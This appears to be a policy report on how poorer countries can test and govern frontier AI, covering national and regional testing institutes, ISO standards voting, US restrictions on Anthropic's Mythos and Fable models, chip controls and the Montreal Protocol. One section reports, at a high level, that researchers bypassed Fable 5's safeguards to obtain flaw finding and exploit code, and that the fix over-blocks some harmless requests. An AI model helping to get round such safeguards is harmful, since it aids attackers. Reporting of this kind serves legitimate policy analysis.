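A national institute makes the most sense for questions that nobody else is likely to answer. For example, Kenya's bank regulator might have to decide whether banks may let an AI agent move customers' money. An institute could expand Kenya's ten fraud tasks into several hundred, translate them properly and test the agents that banks want to buy. It wouldn't need a secret model or a cyber range to do this. Testing whether the same model can help design a biological weapon would be far harder, and Kenya could do little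 with the result except pass it on.

A national institute can study open-weight models without the developer's permission. In July, AISI reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute with enough hardware could therefore learn something about what the best closed models could do about half a year before. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in the spring.

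Regional institutes, which the AI policy group Encode has proposed, would spread the fixed costs of testing. Kiswahili is spoken across much of East Africa, so one good set of Kiswahili tests could serve Kenya, Tanzania and several of their neighbours. If ten countries shared a cyber range at a hypothetical cost of $500,000, each would pay $50,000. A region would also have more bargaining power with developers, since a company loses more by ignoring ten markets than one. But the members would have to agree on where to put the institute and which models to test first, and a government might hesitate to reveal weaknesses in its own systems to a neighbour.

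Some testing resources are already shared. AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, and other parts of its evaluation system. The network's data and methods for the language test are available through the open-source toolkit Moonshot. Free software saves a new institute months of work, but the institute still needs computers, secure rooms and staff.

A shared cyber range would be more valuable than shared software, but riskier. Each additional user makes it more likely that details of the tests will leak, and developers could then train models on them or criminals could learn from them. Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and methods while keeping the most sensitive material, such as data on biological weapons, private. A shared facility could apply the same rule by letting visiting teams run a dangerous test and keep the results, but not the test itself.

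Accepting another country's results is the cheapest remedy and is often good enough. After Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences. A power company in Brazil can follow that advice without seeing the range or paying for a run. The main drawback in this case was timing. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November but did not publish its results until 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. Governments that rely on published results may have no time to prepare before a release unless testers agree to warn them privately.

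Governments that rely on another country's tests must also trust the tester's motives. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI, the American testing body, takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. The finding may well be right, but a government choosing between American and Chinese suppliers has reason to want a second opinion. It can get one on Kimi K3, because anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the test on the same weights, but it would need the developer's permission to retest a closed model.

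The International AI Safety Report lets governments share evidence without sharing tests. It grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, AISI coordinated it, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. It reviews the science of AI safety and records where experts disagree. A finance ministry could use it to decide which dangers to spend money on, but not whether a newly released model is safe to install. The United Nations panel does similar work, and governments that distrust a British-run project may accept the panel's findings more readily because its membership is wider.

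China, which is outside the network, has its own initiative to pool evaluation. It could attract governments that have no way to join the network, especially if it offers training and compute as well as results. Participants would have to trust China as much as the network's members trust the United States and Britain. The pool could test Chinese open-weight models thoroughly, but American companies are unlikely to give it unreleased models with the safeguards off, so its findings on their models would probably come later and be less complete.

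Governments could benefit from two rival pools if both publish their methods. If the network and a Chinese-led group separately tested the same open-weight model and found the same weakness, a country that doesn't fully trust either would have good reason to believe the finding.

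## Who writes AI safety standards, and who adopts them?

Governments can compare test results more easily if they agree on what to test, which terms to use and what a developer must do with the findings. Technical standards are one way to reach that agreement. Experts from rich countries, China and large technology companies write most international AI standards. Poorer countries can vote on them, but they send fewer people and often abstain. Few organisations anywhere have adopted the standards so far, so unequal capacity explains only part of the low uptake.

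A technical standard is a document of rules or guidelines for repeated use, agreed by expert consensus and approved by a recognised body. Some standards make things work together. Railways, for example, need a common gauge to run trains on one another's tracks. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) explains that most work on AI standards instead aims to reduce harm or to help companies cope with different national laws. An AI company can sell a model without following any safety standard, so it usually needs an incentive from the law, its customers or its reputation to follow one.

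### From a draft to a rule

The main international committee for AI standards is JTC 1/SC 42, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC run jointly. Each country has one member, usually its national standards institute. A government's AI safety institute can therefore contribute only by advising that member or asking it to nominate one of the safety institute's experts. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that the safety institutes had mostly stayed out of the committee's work.

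The committee took about four years to produce ISO/IEC 42001, its standard for managing AI, which came out in 2023. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying it in April 2020 and approved the project in October 2020. At least 75% of voting national members must approve a draft before publication, according to ISO (2025). A second vote on the final text has the same threshold.

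ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for it, how staff assess its risks and how they correct problems. It does not set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company could meet the standard and still release a dangerous model. Roberts and Ziosi think formal standards suit settled procedures like these, and that bodies that work faster, such as AI safety institutes, should write the detailed tests. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and developers may release several generations of frontier models in that time.

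Publishing a standard changes little by itself. A national body can reissue it as a national standard. Auditors can then check whether organisations meet it and certify those that do, which is called conformity assessment. Governments can give the standard more force by citing it in law or by asking companies that bid for public contracts for a certificate. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate policy goal.

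### Votes and experts

SC 42 had 31 voting members and 16 observers in December 2020, according to ISO. By 2025, it had 45 voting members and 25 observers. A public list names 41 of the voting members, and about a third of those 41 are low- or middle-income countries. Low- and middle-income countries had a similar share at the Bletchley and Paris summits.

| World Bank income group | Voting members on the list |
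| --- | --- |
| High | 28, including Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States |
| Upper-middle | 6: Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Türkiye |
| Lower-middle | 4: Egypt, India, Philippines, Zimbabwe |
| Low | 3: DR Congo, Rwanda, Uganda |

Suppose only these 41 countries vote on a draft and all the high-income members support it. If the 13 others vote against it, only 68% approve and the draft fails. If ten of the 13 abstain and three vote against it, the draft passes with 28 of 31 votes, or 90%, because ISO rules don't count abstentions. China, India and Rwanda are unlikely to vote as a bloc very often, but a poorer country that abstains still gives up a vote equal to Germany's.

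Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported that Global South members often abstained and Global North members brought far larger delegations. One expert estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the work. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Some of those companies also place experts on several national committees, so one company can influence the votes of several countries.

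The interviews focused on fairness in language models, and there is very little public data on who proposes or drafts standards. The committee's list of officers gives a rough check. In November 2024, people from high-income countries held 15 of its 17 posts, and China and South Africa held one each. Editors, who manage the text of a standard, came from a similarly small group of countries. Of the 11 projects whose editors the committee reappointed in October 2020, one had an Indian editor, one a Chinese editor, and the other nine had editors from Britain, France, Germany or Japan.

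China also prepares at home on a scale few countries could match. SESEC (2026), a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that China aimed to publish at least 50 national and industry AI standards by 2026 and to take part in at least 20 international ones. More than 400 people attended a meeting of China's national AI standards committee in December 2025, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025*.

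### What would adoption cost India?

India shows that a lower-middle-income country can help write the standards. Gautam Banerjee, an Indian expert, edited the committee's 2022 standard on managing big-data analytics. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists the committee's projects and the Indian experts who have volunteered for them. If this work is unpaid, the experts or their employers probably bear much of the cost.

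Published figures on that cost are scarce, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a full-time expert costs $40,000 a year, needs 18 months to learn the work and then spends three years helping to write a standard. Two meetings abroad each year, at $4,000 each, bring the total over four and a half years to $216,000. Copying the finished text might take one official six months and cost $20,000. If 200 companies then pay $30,000 each for preparation and an audit, they spend $6 million in total. A legal requirement would also need inspectors, whom the government has to pay every year.

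With these numbers, writing the standard costs more than ten times as much as copying it, but certification costs far more than either. Infosys, a large Indian IT company that Roberts and Ziosi cite as an early user of ISO/IEC 42001, could easily pay $30,000, but a start-up with five employees might not be able to. India could limit the burden by asking for certificates only from companies that sell AI for risky uses, such as diagnosing patients.

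### Why do countries not adopt a standard?

A government may lack the staff or laboratories to apply a standard, find that the standard does not fit local needs, or deliberately reject it. We can tell these reasons apart by what would lead the government to adopt the standard. Money and training would help in the first case, a different text in the second, and perhaps nothing in the third.

A lack of capacity affects countries before there is a standard to adopt. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, describes delegations that lack the expertise to follow a technical process, ministries that cannot form a position and governments with no budget to send anyone.

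Poor fit is a problem for rich countries too. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects people from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. Poorer countries may also have different priorities. Okolo and Raji explain that the African Union's AI strategy treats environmental damage as a main category of risk, partly because of the continent's experience with mining and oil spills.

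Some refusals to help write or adopt AI standards have little to do with capacity. Argentina has promised not to regulate AI in advance, and Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from standards-making, though it could afford to send experts. The European Union has also judged some ISO and IEC standards inadequate for its AI law and is having its own written.

### How do rules spread?

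Countries can also take on AI rules that did not start in SC 42.

| Route | What brings countries or companies in | Legal force | Say for poorer countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Access to the European market | Binding on AI sold or used in the EU | No vote |
| Council of Europe convention | A government's decision to join | Binding on countries that ratify, once in force | A few helped negotiate it |
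| African Union and ASEAN texts | Membership of the region | None | They wrote the texts |
| Company practice | Buying a company's product | Mostly contracts | Very little |

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, with stricter duties for riskier uses. European standards bodies are writing the detailed standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. The law can spread abroad through the Brussels effect, in which companies sell the European version of a product everywhere because one version is cheaper to maintain, or foreign parliaments copy parts of the law.

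The evidence that other countries copy the EU's approach is stronger. Okolo and Raji found bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico that sort AI by risk, as the EU does, although all were still pending in mid-2025. Chile's bill has four levels of risk, Mexico's three and Brazil's two. Argentina's president has since rejected regulating AI in advance, so a bill that resembles the EU law is weak evidence that a country will adopt such rules. Roberts and Ziosi thought it very unclear whether companies would apply the EU's AI standards elsewhere. If they don't, a Kenyan hospital may get no extra protection, even though a Kenyan start-up that sells software in Germany will have to meet European rules.

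China's market may have a similar effect. SESEC expects European companies that work with Chinese state-affiliated or large private firms to face requests for assessment under a new Chinese standard, even though the standard is voluntary. A supplier from Vietnam or Pakistan could face the same request with fewer people to handle it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The treaty is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 countries and the EU as signatories, but only the EU has ratified the treaty. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. The convention does not bind anyone yet, because it needs five ratifications to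 enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states.

Eight of the 20 countries are middle-income, and all eight are in Europe or the Caucasus. No African country has signed. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, but only Uruguay, which the World Bank classes as high-income, has signed. The United States has signed, but the current administration opposes global governance of AI and seems unlikely to seek ratification.

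Countries that ratify can also choose how to deal with private companies, which build nearly all frontier models, so the effect of ratification on developers will vary by country. The EU and Norway have declared they will apply the convention's main obligations to companies, while Ukraine has said it will take other measures.

Regional texts reach many more poor countries, but they are voluntary. The African Union's July 2024 strategy covers skills, infrastructure, benefits and risks, and Okolo and Raji see it as a possible basis for a binding agreement. In April 2025, 49 of the union's 55 members endorsed a separate declaration on AI. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, published a guide in February 2024 that is easier to put into practice. It has case studies and a risk assessment template that companies can use without waiting for a law, and it matches each of three risk levels to a degree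 of human oversight.

Company practice spreads fastest. Developers' associations, research consortia and AI safety institutes publish benchmarks and guidance that often work like formal standards, and which they can revise quickly. The number of standards and guidance documents is a problem for a small ministry. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees felt overwhelmed by the options. According to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*, a database that the main standards bodies launched in 2025 covers more than 700 AI standards and technical reports.

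Governments could have more influence on companies if they bought AI together. At the New Delhi summit, a policy lead from the Canadian developer Cohere proposed coordinating procurement rules internationally so that companies would not have to comply with each country's rules separately (Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026)).

### Do early standards favour their authors?

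Schoemaker argues that standards "encode the assumptions of whoever writes them", while everyone else pays to adapt. The first approach to become established is also not necessarily the best. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) raises a similar political objection, that a few large economies cannot decide AI governance alone.

The usual argument for copying an existing standard is that it saves scarce capacity. This is a good argument for definitions and management procedures, since a Rwandan official gains little from writing a new definition of machine learning. It is weaker for standards on fairness or acceptable risk, where countries disagree about values, and for tests in local languages. A government can also copy most of a text and change the parts that do not fit. But a country that has no auditors may still have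 to pay foreign firms to certify its own companies.

Early authors gain more from a standard that is hard to replace. A country that has laid thousands of kilometres of railway track cannot easily change its gauge. A risk assessment procedure is much easier to replace, because AI systems do not need identical safety procedures to work together. Early safety standards are therefore less likely than early technical ones to lock in countries that adopt them later.

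AI agents may be an exception. Costa Rica told the Geneva meeting that countries will need ways to verify an agent's identity, trace who authorised it and revoke its permissions, according to the United Nations transcript. An agent that books hospital appointments in one country and pays for them in another can work only if both systems accept the same credentials. Once banks and ministries have built their systems around one format, changing it will be expensive. Poorer countries with only one or two experts to send would probably gain more by sending them to talks on agent credentials than to a revision of ISO/IEC 42001.

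Adding participants also has a drawback. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that newcomers sometimes reopened nearly settled questions because few of them could attend regularly. The interviewees wanted small, continuing grants for experts from the Global South. Funding one person for four years would probably do more than funding four people to attend one meeting each.

### Costa Rica's proposal for 2027

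Costa Rica calls the safety measures it proposed in Geneva "minimal viable interoperability". They are meant to let countries understand and use one another's rules and findings without having identical laws. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) lists consistent documentation as part of the proposal, alongside shared terms, risk categories, incident reports and multilingual tests.

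This fits Costa Rica's wider view of regulation. In another discussion, summarised in Digital Watch's *Conversation*, Costa Rica argued that each country should adapt its rules to its own circumstances and might innovate first and regulate later. A common incident form would allow that, because governments could report failures in the same format without having the same laws.

Ten countries with ten different sets of documents would need 45 agreements to match every pair, but only ten if each matched its documents to one common format. Chatham House expects common evaluation methods to spare developers from paying for duplicate certification, especially in countries with little technology of their own. It also thinks that, because the work is technical, it can go ahead despite geopolitical tension. The proposal would not bind the United States or China, so it could make their models easier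 to compare but not safer.

The ten months between Costa Rica's proposal and the Global Dialogue's session in May 2027 are too short for a new ISO standard, so governments would have to build on existing texts. Shared terms should be the easiest to agree on. SC 42 published a standard on AI concepts and terminology in 2022 and later supported making it free to read, which matters to ministries that would otherwise have to buy it. Compatible incident reports also seem feasible if governments begin with a short form covering what happened, which model was involved and who was harmed.

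Risk categories will be harder to reconcile. ASEAN classifies AI systems by how much human oversight they need, while the African Union classifies risks by the kind of harm. A data centre that drains a town's water supply is an environmental risk in the African Union's strategy but has no obvious level in the ASEAN guide. Governments could still record both the oversight a system needs and the kinds of harm it could cause.

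Costa Rica's longer-term goal is mutual recognition of tests and audits, which requires countries to trust the bodies that conduct them. Most poorer countries have no such body. They would accept certificates from Singapore or Britain but have none of their own to offer in return.

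## What follows when access to the strongest models is restricted?

A country with no testing body can still learn something about a model by using it, and can also use it to look for flaws in the country's computer systems. In 2026 the American company Anthropic, and then the US government, limited who could use the strongest models. Anthropic loosened its limits over the following months. The government's ban on foreign users lasted less than three weeks, but it gave other countries reason to worry that they could suddenly lose access.

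### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance and wrote working attacks for many of them.

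Anthropic wanted the organisations behind widely used software to fix such flaws before anyone else had a similar model. It named 11 launch partners besides itself, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 organisations that it did not name.

Few foreign governments could use the model or see it demonstrated. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI had access and published an evaluation in April. In mid-May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from the largest economies.

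The programme grew on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many of them supply power, water, health care or communications, and that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic did not name the organisations or the countries.

The only list of countries comes from the Financial Times, which relied on one unnamed person. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the list: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that TechCrunch called them "countries friendly to the U.S."

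If the list is right, India was the only country in the Global South with access. An Indian company in the programme could use the model, but in July the Indian government was still asking the United States for access to one of Anthropic's withheld models.

### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that passed risky questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners could use it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier Anthropic had believed that no existing safeguards were good enough for such a release.

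Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both versions off for everyone. Its other models kept working. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes as unprecedented.

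Some organisations kept access to the older Mythos Preview after the US order. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) lists the American companies Dragos and Cisco among them, and reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Anthropic had offered the EU access only days before the order, after weeks of negotiation.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that all eight models tested on the attack code could write it. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7,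 from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose later model, Kimi K3, anyone can download.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that there were more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

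Several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry complaints and fear of foreign competition, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that officials did not give those reasons. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for tests. It did not promise the same to other governments, although it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. The settlement therefore gave even better access to the country with the most testing capacity.

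### Who can use Mythos in December 2026?

Access is now much wider. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, the public version of Anthropic's newest model, through a service available in their country. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the less restricted version, which costs 68% less per token than Mythos Preview did at launch. Security workers can apply for this version through three tiers set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

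| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing attack code | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on power grids or interbank transfer systems | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

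The programme's rules do not limit it to a list of friendly countries, but Anthropic's terms exclude some places, including China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the exclusion to companies controlled from those places. A Chinese-owned bank in Kenya would therefore probably be ineligible, even if a Kenyan-owned competitor qualified.

For most poorer countries, the paperwork and security requirements may be a bigger obstacle than nationality. A government team that wants Red Team Access must state who leads it and roughly how large it is, and provide evidence of skill, such as professional certificates, published research or an earlier test report. It also needs background checks, devices that the organisation controls and phishing-resistant logins. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require such logins. These are sensible precautions against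 theft, but agencies with the weakest security will have the most trouble meeting them.

The top tier also has a political problem, because Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. If Kenya's central bank wanted to stage an attack on its own payment system, it would have to explain to both of them what it could not do with a lower tier. Some central banks would rather not tell a foreign government what worries them.

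Defenders can also get some of the benefit without using Mythos directly. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced work with security companies to build the model into their products. A hospital could then receive a repair from Mythos but could not use the model to develop an attack. The hospital would need less expertise, though someone there would still have to check and install the repair.

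### Protecting some defenders and leaving out others

The security case for restricting Mythos was strong in April. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders must confirm each flaw, write a repair and get users to install it. By early June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the slowest part of the work had shifted from finding flaws to getting them fixed. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, criminals could have found many of the same flaws while developers were still reading the reports.

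Outsiders benefited from the delay too. The flaws Mythos found included several in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and Linux's developers repaired them. A ministry in Bolivia that runs Linux gets that protection by installing the update, even if nobody in Bolivia has ever used Mythos.

Shared repairs don't protect software that only one organisation uses. Suppose a Bolivian bank wrote its own payment system 20 years ago. No Glasswing partner will look for flaws in it, and the bank can search only with weaker tools. Once attackers have a model as good as Mythos, they can use it to search the bank's system too.

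The bank might not have long to prepare. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. At least one company, OpenAI, has met that timeline, since its GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network in November. A security team that first got access to Mythos in October had only about two months to prepare before the predicted period began.

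Why not simply admit every bank? Let *p* be the chance that an applicant will misuse the model or let someone steal access to it, *H* the harm if that happens, and *B* the benefit if the applicant is honest and careful. Admitting the applicant does more good than harm on average if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*

If the harm would be 500 times the benefit, admission makes sense only when *p* is below 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. A large American bank with a long public record may meet that standard. An equally honest bank in a country with few security certificates may not, because the company checking it has less evidence about it. A policy designed purely for safety can therefore admit nearly the same members as one that favours rich allies.

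The same calculation shows why products that return only repairs are valuable. If they cut the possible harm from 500 times the benefit to 10 times, it makes sense to admit any applicant whose *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. All these numbers are invented, but any product that makes misuse less harmful lets a company admit people it knows less about.

Restriction also makes the danger harder to check. In April, most governments had to rely on Anthropic's description of Mythos and on AISI's published test. The June order went further by barring safety institutes outside the United States, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). While the order was in force, a foreign institute that obtained the tasks in question could run them on Kimi K2.7 but not on Fable 5, so it could not test whether the newer model was more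 dangerous. Anthropic reported that CAISI, the American testing body, considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is useful evidence, but other governments had to accept it from a company that wanted to resume selling the model and an agency of the government that had banned it.

### Safety or strategy?

Governments may accept safety-based restrictions that keep a dangerous capability from people who might misuse it, wherever they live, but resent strategic restrictions that keep one country ahead of its rivals. Pakistan's complaint about "gatekeeping" suggests this, and controls on nuclear exports have led to similar arguments.

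Restrictions on access are often motivated by both safety and national advantage. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it warned of severe consequences for public safety if these capabilities spread, but it also wrote that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A Brazilian official could reasonably wonder which motive would decide whether Brazil got access.

Outsiders can still infer something about the reasons for a restriction from whom it covers and what ends it. Anthropic's own limits on Mythos look mostly safety-based, because they excluded nearly all Americans as well as foreigners and loosened as Anthropic developed better safeguards. The reasons for its choice of partners are less clear. Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people, but such organisations are concentrated in rich countries, and it expanded the programme after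 working closely with the US government.

The June order looks more strategic. As written, it let any American keep using Fable 5, including one who meant harm, while barring a Canadian engineer who worked on the model's safeguards. American organisations were also the first to regain access to Mythos 5. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order did little to stop the behaviour described in the Amazon report, because people could get the same help from other models.

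The order can also be read as a safety measure. A reported failure of the safeguards prompted it, and the government lifted it after Anthropic fixed the failure. The order may have focused on foreigners partly because officials used export controls, which are designed to stop technology from reaching foreigners and are poorly suited to recalling a product at home. The government had also put pressure on OpenAI, which initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

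The motive is even harder to identify because the Department of War and Anthropic were in court over the department's decision, earlier in the year, to label the company a supply chain risk. Foreign governments therefore had to consider whether the order was about safety, American advantage or a dispute with one company, with little in the letter to help them decide.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcoming the end of the restrictions but criticising the ad hoc policymaking. A published process would help foreign governments as well as American companies. If the United States stated which capability had caused a ban and what test would end it, AISI or Japan's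 institute could at least judge whether the reason made sense.

### Chips and country tiers

American controls on chips affect who can build and run AI. They have had strategic aims from the start, though they may also slow the development of dangerous models. In January 2025, the Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could import advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were almost entirely barred from importing them. Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Switzerland, faced caps on large purchases.

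No country in Africa or Latin America was in the top tier. Thirteen of the 15 countries on the Financial Times' Glasswing list were, all except India and Switzerland. This overlap does not prove that Anthropic chose partners by alliance, because the same countries have many of the companies whose software the world depends on. But a government outside both groups would probably notice how similar they are.

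In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the tiers never took full effect. Chinese companies got around some of the remaining export controls by renting American chips in data centres abroad.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to these companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also affects third countries. A data-centre owner in Malaysia, for example, may have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers.

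### Have governments changed course?

So far, the clearest response to the restrictions has been to ask for access. The EU negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, and India took its request to Washington. Members of the G7 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. In *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, Thailand's national cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT, told security teams how to apply to Anthropic's programme. These governments seem to have concluded that they need the American models more than they dislike depending on them.

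There is much less evidence that the June order drove anyone away. In Canada, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) described shockwaves through the technology industry, but alarm does not show that customers cancelled contracts. The best-known efforts to build national AI capacity, such as India's shared chips and the Emirati Falcon models, began before 2026, so the order cannot have caused them. Chatham House notes that some countries prefer Chinese open-source models, but does not link this to the order. The ban was also short and affected two models that had been out for three days, so few customers had time to depend on them. A longer ban on an established model would be a better test.

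Chatham House expects the trusted-partner scheme to increase fears of a gap in cybersecurity between countries with access and those without. It also argues that tighter controls will not fully prevent powerful models from spreading. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the American law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. If many companies start checking, foreigners could find it harder to use American models even when no ban is in force.

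Chinese open-weight models are the main alternative for governments that want to avoid this risk, because the US government cannot cut off a model that a ministry has already downloaded. However, these models were still about half a year behind the best closed ones in AISI's July comparison on cyber tasks. That gap may hardly matter to a ministry checking a website for common mistakes, and even Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws described in the Amazon report. It matters a great deal if an attacker has somehow obtained a current frontier model, because the attacker may find flaws that the ministry's model misses.

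American chip controls may also slow improvements to the free Chinese models that serve as an alternative. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in making the controls look harmful. If its forecast is right, controls aimed at Chinese companies would also delay better free models for users elsewhere, such as a ministry in Nairobi.

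A move to open-weight models would also reduce safety. Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default so that it can detect misuse and cut off the user, which no developer can do with a downloaded model. Restrictions that push honest users towards downloaded models increase demand for models that criminals can use unobserved.

The June order may also make access to American models a weaker incentive to join a safety agreement, because governments now have reason to doubt that they would keep that access.

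## How were poorer countries brought into ozone and climate agreements?

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. They also gave developing countries more time to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do it. Every country eventually joined. Later climate agreements have been much less successful, though they also set differentiated obligations, which are lighter, later or better funded for poorer members.

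### Time, trade and money

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that rich countries used 88% of CFCs when governments first signed the Montreal Protocol, although they had less than a quarter of the world's people. Many governments of poorer countries thought that the countries that had caused the damage should pay to stop it.

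Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could make every cut ten years later than rich countries. This delay made joining easier, but it was not enough by itself to protect the ozone layer. The countries had to stay under the 0.3-kilogram limit in the meantime, which would still have allowed China, with 1.1 billion people, to use up to 330,000 tonnes a year. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four obeyed the rules.

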